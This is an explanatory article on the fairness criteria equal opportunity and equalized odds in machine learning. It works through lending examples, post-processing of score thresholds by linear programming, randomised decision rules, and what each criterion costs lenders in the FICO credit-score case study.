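# Equality of opportunity in supervised learning: group thresholds and the decision maker's utility

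## What does equality of opportunity require?

Equality of opportunity, in machine learning, is a test of whether a system that accepts some people and rejects others treats social groups alike. A system passes if it accepts the people who merit acceptance, such as borrowers who would repay a loan, at the same rate in every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the test in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, along with a way to adjust an existing system until it passes. Supervised learning means fitting a rule to past cases with known outcomes and then applying it to new ones. Lenders, employers and courts use such rules, often where the law forbids discrimination. In the United States, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars creditors from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. Researchers on educational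 testing worked out similar criteria in the 1960s and 70s, and machine-learning researchers later rediscovered them, according to the textbook chapter *Classification* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023).

### A lending example

A bank receives mortgage applications. It knows some features of each applicant, such as income and employment history, and it knows the protected attribute A, the group membership on which it must not discriminate. The outcome Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. The bank cannot observe Y when it decides, so it uses past loans to compute a score R, which is higher for applicants who seem more likely to repay. Its decision D is 1 (lend) if R is above a threshold and 0 (don't lend) otherwise. Y=1 is the good outcome and D=1 is the favourable decision.

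Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, invent a pool of 8,000 mortgage applicants in two age groups. Of 6,000 experienced workers 2,000 repay, and of 2,000 young workers 200 repay. The base rate, the share of a group with Y=1, is therefore 33% for the first group and 10% for the second. Suppose that the bank's score sorts these people into three bands:

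| Score band | Experienced, repay | Experienced, default | Young, repay | Young, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,400 | 400 | 80 | 20 |
| Middle | 400 | 800 | 60 | 130 |
| Low | 200 | 2,800 | 60 | 1,650 |
| All | 2,000 | 4,000 | 200 | 1,800 |

If the bank lends only to the high band, every applicant falls into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix. Two rates summarise the matrix. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with Y=1 who get the loan, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with Y=0 who get it.

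| | Experienced | Young |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (Y=1, D=1) | 1,400 | 80 |
| False negatives (Y=1, D=0) | 600 | 120 |
| False positives (Y=0, D=1) | 400 | 20 |
| True negatives (Y=0, D=0) | 3,600 | 1,780 |
| TPR | 1,400 / 2,000 = 70% | 80 / 200 = 40% |
| FPR | 400 / 4,000 = 10% | 20 / 1,800 = 1.1% |

The bank applies the same cut-off to everyone, but among workers who would repay, experienced workers have a 70% chance of getting a loan and young workers have a 40% chance.

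Moving the threshold changes both rates together. If the bank also lends to the middle band, the experienced group's TPR rises to 90% and its FPR to 30%, while the young group's rise to 70% and 8.3%. Each group has its own ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic, a name from signal processing), which plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold, from rejecting everyone (both rates 0) to accepting everyone (both rates 1). A useless score gives a straight diagonal, and a better score gives a curve that bends towards the corner where the TPR is 1 and the FPR is 0.

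### Why not ignore the attribute?

Deleting the protected attribute from the data may not prevent discrimination, because other features can predict the attribute. Hardt and colleagues reject this "fairness through unawareness" because of such features, which they call redundant encodings. For example, a bank that deletes age still has the length of each applicant's credit history. Features that are only weakly correlated with the attribute can also predict it when combined. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use the example of visits to Pinterest, which in the United States had a slight correlation with being female. One visit reveals almost nothing, but a browsing history with many such correlations can identify gender fairly accurately. A model retrained without the attribute will use these correlations to compute essentially the same function as before.

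*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes ways to discriminate while appearing blind to group membership. Redlining, the refusal of financial services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there, is a well-known example. The paper also describes how ignoring group membership can cause harm without any ill will. Suppose the most talented minority students go into engineering, while the most talented majority students go into finance. An organisation that wants talent but knows only the majority's habits will recruit from finance and so take the wrong members of the minority.

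### Why not equal acceptance rates?

A second candidate is demographic parity, also called statistical parity, which requires the same acceptance rate in every group:

P(D=1 | A=0) = P(D=1 | A=1)

Demographic parity is attractive in practice because it can be checked without knowing Y. A bank, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) discusses this problem as selective labels. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends a representativeness check when profiling is used to select people for investigation, and Bargh and colleagues show that this check amounts to demographic parity.

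Hardt and colleagues make two objections to parity, the first of which they take from Dwork and colleagues. Parity constrains how many people the bank accepts in each group, but not which ones. Suppose the bank screens experienced workers carefully and lends to the 1,800 in the high band, 30% of the group, but picks 600 young workers at random, also 30%. Parity holds exactly, yet about 78% of the experienced borrowers repay, compared with about 60 of the 600 young borrowers, or 10%. Dwork and colleagues use the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for the case where a lender deliberately picks bad risks from a group to build a case against it. A bank with little data on young borrowers might also select them this badly by accident, and they would still get the bad track record.

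The second objection is that parity rules out perfectly accurate predictions whenever base rates differ. If the bank could foresee repayment perfectly and set D=Y, it would lend to 33% of experienced and 10% of young applicants, which violates parity. It could comply by raising the lower rate, but it would then have to accept about 667 young workers, knowing that at least 467 of them would default. If it cut the higher rate instead, it would turn away 1,400 experienced workers who would have repaid. Hardt and colleagues argue that the perfect predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory" because it matches what actually happens.

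The strength of this second objection depends on how far one trusts Y. Mitchell and colleagues collect reasons for distrust. The data may record the outcome less accurately for one group than for another, or the difference in base rates may result from injustice even if the outcome was measured accurately. A person who believes either has grounds to prefer parity and little reason to value a perfect predictor of Y. Hardt and colleagues accept that the target variable can be unreliable or biased and say it should be scrutinized case by case. The careless-selection objection is harder to escape because it holds even if Y is accurate and free of injustice.

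### The two criteria

The 2016 paper's answer is to compare like with like, meaning people with the same outcome. A decision satisfies *equalized odds* if D and A are independent conditional on Y. When D, A and Y each take two values, this comes to

P(D=1 | A=0, Y=y) = P(D=1 | A=1, Y=y) for y=0 and y=1.

The line for y=1 equalises true positive rates and the line for y=0 equalises false positive rates. Group membership may still be correlated with the decision, but only to the extent that it is correlated with the outcome. *Equal opportunity* keeps the first of the two lines and drops the second:

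P(D=1 | A=0, Y=1) = P(D=1 | A=1, Y=1)

Equality of opportunity requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. It places no condition on those who would default.

The bank's single cut-off fails this test because the TPR is 70% for experienced workers and 40% for the young. If the bank keeps that cut-off for experienced workers and lends to the young in the middle band and above, the TPR is 70% in both groups and equal opportunity holds. With a finer score, many pairs of thresholds would equalize the TPR, and the bank would want the pair that costs it least. Equalized odds still narrowly fails, because the false positive rates are 10% and 8.3%. Demographic parity fails by a wide margin, with acceptance rates of 30% and 14.5%.

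Equal opportunity is the weaker criterion, and it permits some selections that seem odd. In one variant from Bargh and colleagues, the bank accepts the same 1,800 experienced workers, together with 140 young workers who repay and 460 who default. The true positive rates are again equal at 70%, and this time the acceptance rates match too, at 30%. But the false positive rate is now 26% among the young and 10% among the experienced. Even the random draw satisfies equal opportunity if the bank draws 70% of young applicants, which means about 1,260 bad loans. Equalized odds would exclude that draw, since its false positive rate is 70% among the young and 10% among the experienced. Equal opportunity therefore permits careless selection, but the bank bears the losses, whereas parity harmed the qualified young workers whom the bank passed over. Hardt and colleagues describe this as moving the burden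 of uncertainty from the protected class to the decision maker.

Equalized odds and demographic parity, on the other hand, can hardly ever hold together. A group with base rate p has the acceptance rate p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR. If both groups share the same TPR and FPR, the difference between their acceptance rates is

(p₀ − p₁)(TPR − FPR),

where p₀ and p₁ are the two base rates. This is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR = FPR. In the second case people who would repay have no better chance of a loan than people who would default, and the bank might as well toss a coin. Another of the variants in Bargh and colleagues has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30% in both groups, and the acceptance rates come out at 43% and 34%.

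A perfect predictor (D=Y) meets both of the 2016 criteria, because its TPR is 1 and its FPR is 0 in every group, whatever the base rates. The criteria get easier to meet as predictions get more accurate. Hardt and colleagues count this as a main advantage over parity, since it gives a lender that wants to comply at less cost a reason to predict better for the groups it now predicts badly. But terrible decisions can also meet both criteria. Rejecting everybody does, and so does lending to a random 30% of all applicants. The paper therefore pairs its criteria with the aim of minimising an expected loss.

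### When D=1 is bad news

The names of these rates depend on which outcome is labeled 1, and the literature is not consistent. In studies of pretrial release, D=1 usually means detention. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) uses Y=1 for a defendant who would commit a violent crime if released, so a false positive is someone detained who would not have committed one. The paper's "predictive equality" requires equal false positive rates across groups. If both labels are swapped, so that 1 means release and good conduct, predictive equality becomes equal opportunity, which requires that defendants who would not offend have the same chance of release in every group. A reader who keeps the lending labels will mistake predictive equality for a condition on the defendants who would offend.

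The same mistake is easy to make in lending, because work on default prediction often codes default as the positive class. Hardt and colleagues describe Y as default in their introduction, but in discussing equal opportunity they use Y=1 for an applicant who does not default, and only this second coding fits the definition. They also write Ŷ for the decision, which is written here as D.

### What "oblivious" means

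Both criteria, like demographic parity, are *oblivious*, the paper's term for a property that depends only on the joint distribution of the prediction, the outcome and the group. For yes-or-no variables, that distribution consists of eight proportions, one for each cell of the confusion matrix in each of two groups. An auditor can check either criterion from the eight counts in the bank's table, without seeing the applicants' features or the model. This is often the only kind of audit available, because commercial credit scores are proprietary.

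An oblivious test cannot reveal why a score differs between groups, as Hardt and colleagues prove with two imaginary worlds. In the first, one feature, such as the language an applicant speaks at home, just tracks group membership, and another, such as financial activity, is related to the group only through repayment. The most accurate score adds the two, so it marks some people down for their group, which looks like profiling. In the second, wealth alone determines the chance of repayment, and the groups differ in wealth. The most accurate score is then wealth itself, which few people would call profiling.

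The paper then picks probabilities that give outcome, group and best score the same joint distribution in both worlds. The best score violates equalized odds in both, and the same correction fixes it, which is to subtract a number that depends on the group. In the first world, the correction removes the profiling. In the second, it shifts people's scores by group even though only their wealth affected repayment, which the paper calls "corrective discrimination". No oblivious test can distinguish the two worlds, and access to the features doesn't help unless somebody knows what they mean or how they cause one another. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation as a reason to investigate, and don't take a pass as proof of fairness.

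## How does post-processing find the thresholds?

Hardt and colleagues use post-processing, which leaves the trained model alone and changes only the decisions based on its output. This suits a bank that buys scores from a credit bureau and can't retrain the model behind them. The bank replaces its old rule with a *derived predictor*, which is any rule, possibly randomized, that uses only the existing score (or the existing decision) and the applicant's group. The bank needs the joint distribution of score, group and outcome to design the rule, and can estimate it from past loans. It then needs only a new applicant's score and group to apply the rule.

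Hardt and colleagues look for the derived predictor with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the criterion. The loss ℓ(d, y) measures how bad decision d is when the outcome is y. For example, ℓ(1, 0) is the loss from lending to someone who defaults, and ℓ(0, 1) is the loss from turning away someone who would have repaid. The method is still a common starting point. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), for instance, uses it as a benchmark before adding a further step.

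### Adjusting a yes-or-no decision

Suppose first that the bank has no score, only the old rule's decision on each applicant. Within a group, a derived predictor can then tell apart only the people whom the old rule accepted and the people whom it rejected. Let q₁ be the chance that the new rule accepts a person whom the old rule accepted, and q₀ the chance that it accepts a person whom the old rule rejected. Each group has its own pair, so with two groups four probabilities describe every possible derived predictor. The new rates in a group are

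new FPR = q₁·FPR + q₀·(1 − FPR)

new TPR = q₁·TPR + q₀·(1 − TPR)

The extreme settings give four points:

| q₁ | q₀ | What the new rule does | Resulting (FPR, TPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Rejects everybody | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | Keeps the old decisions | (FPR, TPR) |
| 0 | 1 | Reverses the old decisions | (1 − FPR, 1 − TPR) |
| 1 | 1 | Accepts everybody | (1, 1) |

On a plot of TPR against FPR, these points are the corners of a four-sided figure. The bank can reach every point in the figure, and none outside it, by varying q₁ and q₀. Hardt and colleagues call the figure a polytope, the general word for a shape with flat sides.

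Each group has its own polytope. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the bank has to choose a point where the two polytopes overlap. Equal opportunity only requires them to be at the same height, since the TPR is on the vertical axis. Both rates and the expected loss are linear in the four probabilities, so finding the best derived predictor is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

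### A worked example

Suppose two groups, A and B, are equally large, and half the people in each have Y=1. Here A names a group, not the protected attribute. False positives and false negatives each have a loss of 1. The old rule puts group A at (0.10, 0.60) and group B at (0.20, 0.80), where each pair gives the false positive rate and then the true positive rate. Group A's error rate is (0.10 + 0.40)/2 = 0.25, and group B's is (0.20 + 0.20)/2 = 0.20. The mean error rate is 0.225.

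Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, write out the linear program for the case where all errors cost the same. The coefficient on each probability is a difference between two shares of the population. Consider a₁, the chance of keeping an acceptance in group A. Unqualified members of A whom the old rule accepted are 2.5% of the population and qualified ones are 15%, so the coefficient is 0.025 − 0.15 = −0.125. With a₀, b₁ and b₀ defined in the same way, the error to minimise is

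0.5 − 0.125a₁ + 0.125a₀ − 0.15b₁ + 0.15b₀

where 0.5 is the error from rejecting everybody. The constraints are that all four probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and that

0.60a₁ + 0.40a₀ = 0.80b₁ + 0.20b₀ (equal TPR)

0.10a₁ + 0.90a₀ = 0.20b₁ + 0.80b₀ (equal FPR)

Equal opportunity drops the last line. The solutions are:

| Rule | Group A (FPR, TPR) | Group B (FPR, TPR) | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
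| Old rule | (0.10, 0.60) | (0.20, 0.80) | 0.225 |
| Cheapest equal opportunity | (0.10, 0.60) | (0.15, 0.60) | 0.2625 |
| Cheapest equalized odds | (0.156, 0.625) | (0.156, 0.625) | 0.266 |

Under equal opportunity, the rule that loses the decision maker the least utility leaves decisions for group A unchanged and rejects a random quarter of the people in group B whom the old rule accepted. A qualified person's chance of acceptance in B falls from 80% to 60%.

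The program picks this answer because it adds the fewest errors. Suppose each group has 100 qualified and 100 unqualified people. Dropping a quarter of B's acceptances turns away 20 qualified people and 5 unqualified ones, a net increase of 15 errors. Raising A's TPR to 0.80 instead, by accepting half of A's rejected applicants at random, lets in 20 more qualified people and 45 more unqualified ones. That adds 25 errors on balance and brings the mean error to 0.2875. Setting both TPRs to a value between 0.60 and 0.80 adds between 15 and 25 errors.

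Equal opportunity can be met by moving either group's rate, so the direction of the adjustment depends on the costs. If rejecting a qualified person costs more than 1.25 times as much as accepting an unqualified one, raising A's rate costs less than lowering B's. Above a ratio of 3.125, accepting everybody costs least. For lenders the ratio is usually below 1, because a default costs them more than a missed loan would have earned. The argument that equal opportunity moves the burden of uncertainty to the decision maker is only partly right in this example, because although the decision maker bears more errors, most of the new ones are rejections of qualified people in group B.

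Under equalized odds, the program keeps all of A's acceptances and accepts one in 16 of A's rejected applicants at random (a₁ = 1, a₀ = 0.0625). In B it keeps about 78% of the acceptances and accepts none of the rejected applicants. The acceptance rate for qualified members rises by 2.5 percentage points in A and falls by 17.5 in B. The error rate rises to 0.266 in both groups.

The best solution is not always unique. Awasthi and colleagues point out that when half the population has Y=1, adding the same constant to all four probabilities leaves the error and the fairness constraints unchanged. In the example, no such shift is possible because one probability is already 1 and another is 0.

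### Thresholds on a score

In the example, the bank tosses coins because it knows nothing more about the people within each pool. With a score, it can instead drop the least promising of those it accepted, or add the most promising of those it rejected. Hardt and colleagues therefore expect that using the score directly will give a better result.

Each group now has an ROC curve instead of a single point. The bank can reach any point on the curve with one threshold, and further points by mixing two. If it applies a threshold s to a random share of the group's applicants and a threshold t to the rest, its FPR and TPR are weighted averages of the rates at s and t, so the result lies on the straight line between those two points of the curve. Together, these mixtures fill the *convex hull* of the curve, the smallest shape without dents that contains it.

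Two thresholds are enough to reach any point in the hull of a continuous curve. The rule rejects everyone below the lower threshold, accepts everyone above the upper one, and accepts those in between with a fixed probability.

For equal opportunity, the bank needs points at the same height on every group's curve. If the scores are continuous, each curve passes through every height from 0 to 1, so the bank can use one threshold per group without randomizing any decisions. Hardt and colleagues state only this continuity condition. For the single threshold also to be the least costly way for the bank to reach a given height, the curve must have no dents. Where there is a dent, the hull runs above the curve, and a mixture of thresholds would cost the bank less. A curve has no dents if, within the group, a higher score always means a higher chance of repayment.

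With real data, the true positive rate changes in steps as the threshold moves, so Fairlearn, an open-source Python library that implements the method, typically has to mix two thresholds even to equalize true positive rates exactly. An example in its documentation predicts which diabetes patients will be readmitted to hospital. Women with a score above 0.110 are always predicted to be readmitted, and women between 0.096 and 0.110 get that prediction with a probability of 37%. For men, the band is so narrow and the probability in it so small (0.2%) that the rule is practically a single threshold.

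Equalized odds is harder because the groups must agree in both rates. Without randomisation, this works only where all the curves meet. They always meet at the ends, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Two curves may also cross in between, but the crossing may be a bad trade-off for the lender, and more than two curves will rarely cross at one point. Separate fixed thresholds do suffice when the curves of all groups trace the same path, with different thresholds leading to the same point. Hardt and colleagues call such curves "matching". This happens in their two imaginary worlds, where the best score differs from a fair one only by a number added for each group.

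In general, the bank has to choose a point that lies in every group's hull. At each FPR, the best TPR it can offer all groups is the one it can achieve for the group it predicts worst. The bank can keep a single threshold for the group with the lowest curve at the chosen point, but it must make its decisions less accurate for every other group.

The mortgage bank with 8,000 applicants had equalized the TPR at 70% by lending to young workers in the middle band and above, but the false positive rates were still 10% for experienced workers and 8.3% for the young. The bank can close this gap by ignoring the scores of one in 37 young applicants, picked at random, and lending to 70% of those picked. The TPR among the young stays at 70%, and their false positive rate rises to 10% because the bank now makes 180 loans to young people who default, up from 150. Equalized odds then holds exactly, but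 the bank makes 30 more bad loans and no more loans to young workers who would repay.

Software handles this case in much the same way. *Core concepts*, in the documentation of the error_parity package, describes a mixture of at most two thresholds, plus a random classifier where necessary. In Fairlearn's hospital example, with race as the protected attribute, the curve for Asian patients lies above all the others. To lower it, the program ignores these patients' scores in 44.5% of cases and instead predicts readmission with a probability of 51%. For white patients, it ignores the scores in 7% of cases. Fairlearn's documentation warns that philosophers call this "leveling down", meaning that the better-off group loses and the worse-off group gains nothing in absolute terms.

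### The search for the cheapest point

Once the hulls are known, only one number is left to choose. For equal opportunity it is the common TPR, t. For each t, every group uses the lowest FPR that its hull allows at that height. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected loss is the sum over groups g of

P(g) · [P(Y=0 | g) · FPR_g(t) · ℓ(1, 0) + P(Y=1 | g) · (1 − t) · ℓ(0, 1)]

As t rises, the lender must accept at least as many unqualified people for each further qualified person as for the one before, because the hull is convex. The loss is therefore a convex function of t, so it falls to a minimum and then rises.

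This shape allows a *ternary search*. The program computes the loss at two points, one third and two thirds of the way along the interval. The minimum cannot lie in the outer third next to the point with the higher loss, so the program discards that third and repeats the step on the rest. In the worked example, the error is 0.368 at t = 1/3 and 0.271 at t = 2/3, so the program discards everything below 1/3. The next two points are 5/9 and 7/9, with errors of 0.280 and 0.285, so it discards everything above 7/9. The interval narrows around 0.60 and is about 0.0003 wide after 20 rounds.

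For equalized odds, the program searches over the common FPR instead, along the lower envelope of the groups' hulls, which has no dents either. The loss at a common point (FPR, TPR) is

P(Y=0) · FPR · ℓ(1, 0) + P(Y=1) · (1 − TPR) · ℓ(0, 1)

Hardt and colleagues omit the two probabilities from this objective. The omission is harmless when the outcomes are equally common, as in the worked example, but otherwise it can lead to the wrong point. Of the 8,000 mortgage applicants, 5,800 would default, so raising the FPR by one percentage point affects far more people than lowering the TPR by one point.

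Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, include both the group sizes and the base rates. They also return to linear programming, which works because a hull built from a finite sample is a polygon. They optimise directly over the groups' FPRs and TPRs, then look for thresholds that produce those rates. They choose the mixture expected to change the fewest original decisions when several reach the same target.

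### Is it enough to adjust the output?

A derived predictor uses only a score and a group, whereas a bank that retrained its model with fairness in mind could use every feature of every applicant. Hardt and colleagues prove in Proposition 5.2 that the derived predictor need not do worse if the score is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it equals the true success probability p given all the features X and the group. For any loss function and any oblivious property, some rule derived from this score and the group is at least as good as every other rule that satisfies the property, including rules that use all of X.

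The proof replaces any rule f that uses the features with a derived rule that depends only on score and group. For an applicant with score r, the derived rule ignores the applicant's own features, draws the features of a random person with the same score from the same group, and applies f to those.

For example, suppose that 100 applicants from one group all have p = 0.7, and that 60 are nurses and 40 are carpenters. A rule that accepts only the nurses makes 60 loans, of which 42 are repaid on average. The derived rule accepts each of the 100 with a probability of 60%, so on average it also makes 60 loans, of which 42 are repaid. Occupation makes no difference because p already includes any information about repayment that occupation provides. The same holds at every score and in every group, so the joint distribution of decision, outcome and group doesn't change. The expected loss and any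 oblivious property depend only on this distribution, so they don't change either.

The argument assumes that the outcome takes only two values, since otherwise its mean would not capture everything the features reveal about it. It also assumes that the score is exactly right and takes group membership into account, and that the bank knows the applicant's group when it decides. The loss must not depend on anything about the applicant that the joint distribution leaves out, which excludes a lender who earns more on large loans than on small ones.

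The proposition also doesn't specify the form of the derived rule, which could accept people in some middle range of scores and reject those above. For the two 2016 criteria, the Neyman–Pearson lemma leads to thresholds, because it shows that accepting the people with the highest p gives the highest possible TPR at any given FPR. No rule can therefore do better than the boundary of each group's hull.

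The proposition does not cover the worked example, where the bank had only a yes-or-no decision. Turning a score into a decision discards information that post-processing can't recover. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) studies equalized odds when post-processing starts from a decision. A derived rule can still always attain equalized odds, but the optimality result applies to the score. The paper describes the two sets of findings as complementary.

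No real score is exactly right, so Hardt and colleagues add a bound for scores that are nearly right. They measure the error by the *conditional Kolmogorov distance* between the bank's score R and the Bayes-optimal score R*. Pick a group, an outcome and a threshold, and compare the shares of people whom the two scores place above the threshold. The distance d is the largest gap over all such picks. Theorem 5.6 then states that some equalized-odds rule derived from R satisfies

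loss of the derived rule ≤ lowest loss of any equalized-odds rule + 2√2 · d

and that the same is true for equal opportunity.

The proof is geometric. If the bank applies the same threshold to both scores, neither the FPR nor the TPR differs by more than d, so the two resulting points are at most √2·d apart. The best fair rule is a point in every group's true hull. Each group's estimated hull contains a point within √2·d of it, but the points may differ between groups. Hardt and colleagues draw a line from one of these points to (0, 0) and a line from the other to (1, 1), and show that the estimated hulls share a point at most 2d from the best rule's point. The loss is linear in the two rates, with slope at most √2, so the loss at the shared point is at most 2√2·d higher than the best rule's loss.

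The slope is at most √2 if, for instance, no error has a loss above 1. A lender who measures loss in dollars and can lose $10,000 on a loan must multiply the bound by 10,000. Even on the scale from 0 to 1, the bound is fairly loose. A distance of 0.02 allows an extra loss of 0.057, about a fifth of the total error under equalized odds in the worked example. The bound can be small even when a score is wrong about individuals, because the distance compares only distributions. Two scores may rank the same people differently and still have a distance of zero.

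The theorem also assumes that the bank knows the joint distribution of its own score, the group and the outcome. Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside because large samples make it small, and how trained models perform on limited data is a separate question. Neither result limits the loss from requiring fairness, because both compare the derived rule with the best *fair* rule. That rule may be much worse than the old rule, as the FICO case study shows for credit scores.

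### The objection to coin flips

When a rule randomises, two applicants with the same score from the same group can get opposite decisions. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, add that even the chances are unfair. They apply the two-threshold method to American credit scores on a scale from 0 to 100. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the first is 6.6 times as likely to default as the second. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the applicant at 25. Black applicants between their group's two thresholds have a 97.2% chance, which the rule never gives to a white applicant.

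Small and colleagues fix this with *preferential randomisation*. Between the two thresholds, the chance of acceptance now rises with the score along a polynomial curve, from 0 at the lower threshold to 1 at the upper one, instead of staying flat. This removes the jumps, and any chance of acceptance possible in one group is also possible in the other. The white applicant at 49.5 is now between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one at 25, depending on the curve. They repeat the exercise with COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. In both cases accuracy barely changes, by at most 0.03 percentage points in any group for which they report figures.

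Accuracy stays the same because a group's error rate depends only on its base rate, FPR and TPR. Any two rules that put the group at the same point on the plot therefore make the same number of errors on average, so the bank can choose the more reasonable way of randomising without losing accuracy.

The repair is incomplete, though. Some of the new curves are steep. With one of them, a single point of credit score can change a black applicant's chance by up to 42 percentage points. The group with the lowest ROC curve at the chosen point (Hispanic applicants in the credit data, African-American men in the COMPAS data) keeps a single threshold, where its members' chance still jumps from 0 to 1. And applicants with equal scores in the middle band can still receive different decisions at random.

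One could avoid randomisation by requiring equal opportunity instead of equalized odds, if the scores are fine-grained enough. Avoiding randomisation is not always possible, however. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives a small example with demographic parity in which the only fair deterministic rules accept everybody or reject everybody, each with an error of 1/2. A randomised rule satisfies parity with an error of 3/8.

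The bank can also toss the coins once, in advance, and use the resulting fixed rule for everyone. In *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019) study how closely a fixed rule can imitate a random one. In their method, the bank feeds an applicant's features into a hash function, which turns them into a random-looking number, and accepts the applicant if the intended chance of acceptance is above that number. The same person gets the same answer every time, so a rejected applicant can't keep reapplying until accepted. Over many applicants, the rates stay close to the intended ones.

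But similar people get unrelated numbers. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, prove that this method can treat nearly identical people almost as differently as separate coin tosses would. They also examine the simplest alternative, which is to use one random number for everybody. That preserves the similar treatment of similar people, but the overall rates depend heavily on the draw. Applied to a two-threshold rule, it accepts or rejects the whole middle band at once. Each group is then left with a single threshold, and equalized odds holds only on average over many possible draws, although the bank makes just one.

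Wu and colleagues' own method lies between the two. It uses hash functions that tend to give similar inputs the same number, so similar applicants mostly get the same decision while the overall rates stay near their targets. The bank must first decide what makes two applicants similar. Hardt and colleagues based their criteria on outcomes instead, partly because that judgement is difficult.

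## What does equal opportunity cost the decision maker?

A lender that must equalize true positive rates has fewer rules to choose from than an unconstrained lender, so its maximum profit is the same or lower. The size of any drop depends on the data. Hardt and colleagues calculated it for American credit scores, and later researchers have studied other borrowers and models.

### The FICO case study

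The 2016 case study uses FICO scores, proprietary ratings that American lenders widely use to judge creditworthiness. The sample contains 301,536 scores from 2003, supplied by the credit bureau TransUnion, on a scale from 300 to 850. It covers four racial groups: Asian, black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic. A person counts as a defaulter if they fail to pay a debt for at least 90 days, on any account, in the following 18 to 24 months.

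Lenders commonly require a score of 620 for a prime-rate loan, and at that score 18% of people default on some account. Hardt and colleagues treat this as the lender's break-even point, so a false positive costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as a false negative. If a repaid loan earns 18 units, a default loses 82. The average profit is then zero for an applicant with an 82% chance of repaying, and it rises or falls by one unit for each percentage point above or below that.

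| Rule | What the lender must do | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing; it uses each group's own break-even score | 100% |
| Race-blind | Use one cut-off for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Accept the same share of non-defaulters in every group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Do the same for defaulters as well | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Accept the same share of all applicants in every group | 69.8% |

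The benchmark in the first row uses race to raise profit. For a lender that is not allowed to do this, the baseline is the race-blind rule. Compared with that rule, equal opportunity costs 6.5% of profit, equalized odds 19% and parity 30%.

Ignoring race reduces the decision maker's utility very little in these data, but a group-blind model can misestimate risk for whole groups. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) compares the yearly returns on an American online lender's loans and finds that the lender's decisions favoured Black borrowers and men, whose loans returned less. Adding race and gender to the risk model would correct these errors but would break fair-lending law.

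### Why some criteria cost more than others

A small move away from the break-even score costs the lender almost nothing. Accepting an applicant with an 81% chance of repaying loses one unit on average, while accepting one with a 62% chance loses 20. If a group has ten applicants at every percentage point, lowering the cut-off 5 points below the break-even score costs about 125 units, and lowering it 10 points costs about 500. Doubling the reduction quadruples the cost because the lender accepts more people and each additional one is less likely to repay.

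Within each race, the equal-opportunity cut-off lies between the profit-maximizing cut-off and the one that parity requires, so equal opportunity costs the lender less than parity does (7.2% of maximum profit against 30.2%). Parity moves the cut-offs far from the break-even point because the groups differ so much in how often they default.

Equalized odds reduces the lender's profit for another reason. The scores predict default best for white people, who are most of the lender's customers. Equal opportunity still lets the lender use that accuracy to reject white applicants who would default, but equalized odds makes it give up that accuracy to match the group for which the scores predict default worst.

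Equalized odds can never give the decision maker more utility than equal opportunity, because it is the stricter of the two 2016 criteria. The place of demographic parity in this order depends on the data, and in another dataset it could reduce utility less than either.

Under a race-blind cut-off, black applicants who would repay are much less likely to get a loan than white or Asian applicants who would repay. Equal opportunity lowers the cut-off for black applicants, so more of them get loans, both those who would repay and those who would default. To limit the cost, the lender also raises the cut-off for the group whose non-defaulters had the highest acceptance rate. With a fine-grained score this is always worth doing, since a small increase in a cut-off costs the lender as little as a small decrease. The acceptance rate that non-defaulters in every group now share therefore falls between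 the highest and lowest of the old rates, and some people who would have repaid lose their loans.

Demographic parity reverses the original disparity, so black applicants who would repay find it easier to get a loan than other applicants who would repay. Equalized odds makes the lender more cautious overall, so applicants who would repay find it slightly harder to get a loan in all four groups.

These gains and losses are hypothetical. The model assigns the same gain to every repaid loan and the same loss to every default, whatever the size of the loan or the interest rate. It also counts default on any account, which is far more common than default on a new loan. At a score of 620, only about 2% of new loans default. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because it shows the difference between their two criteria more clearly. If lenders actually break even at 620 with 2% of new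 loans defaulting, a default costs them about 49 times what a repaid loan earns, and the percentages in the table don't apply in that case.

### Later estimates for lenders

*One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is the closest later test. It uses American credit bureau records to compare people in low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods, where the median income is below 80% of the surrounding area's, with everyone else. Default again means being 90 days late on any account, this time within two years. The lender gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default.

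In the most recent training data used by Meursault and colleagues, a lender with a single cut-off accepts 91% of the people who would repay in better-off neighbourhoods and 85% of those in poorer ones. They lower only the cut-off for poorer neighbourhoods until the two rates match, which costs about 0.6% of profit on later data. The 2016 method would cost slightly less because it moves both cut-offs.

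The decision maker loses much less here than in the FICO study, partly because there is less to correct. The gap is only six points, and the poorer neighbourhoods contain fewer than a fifth of the people.

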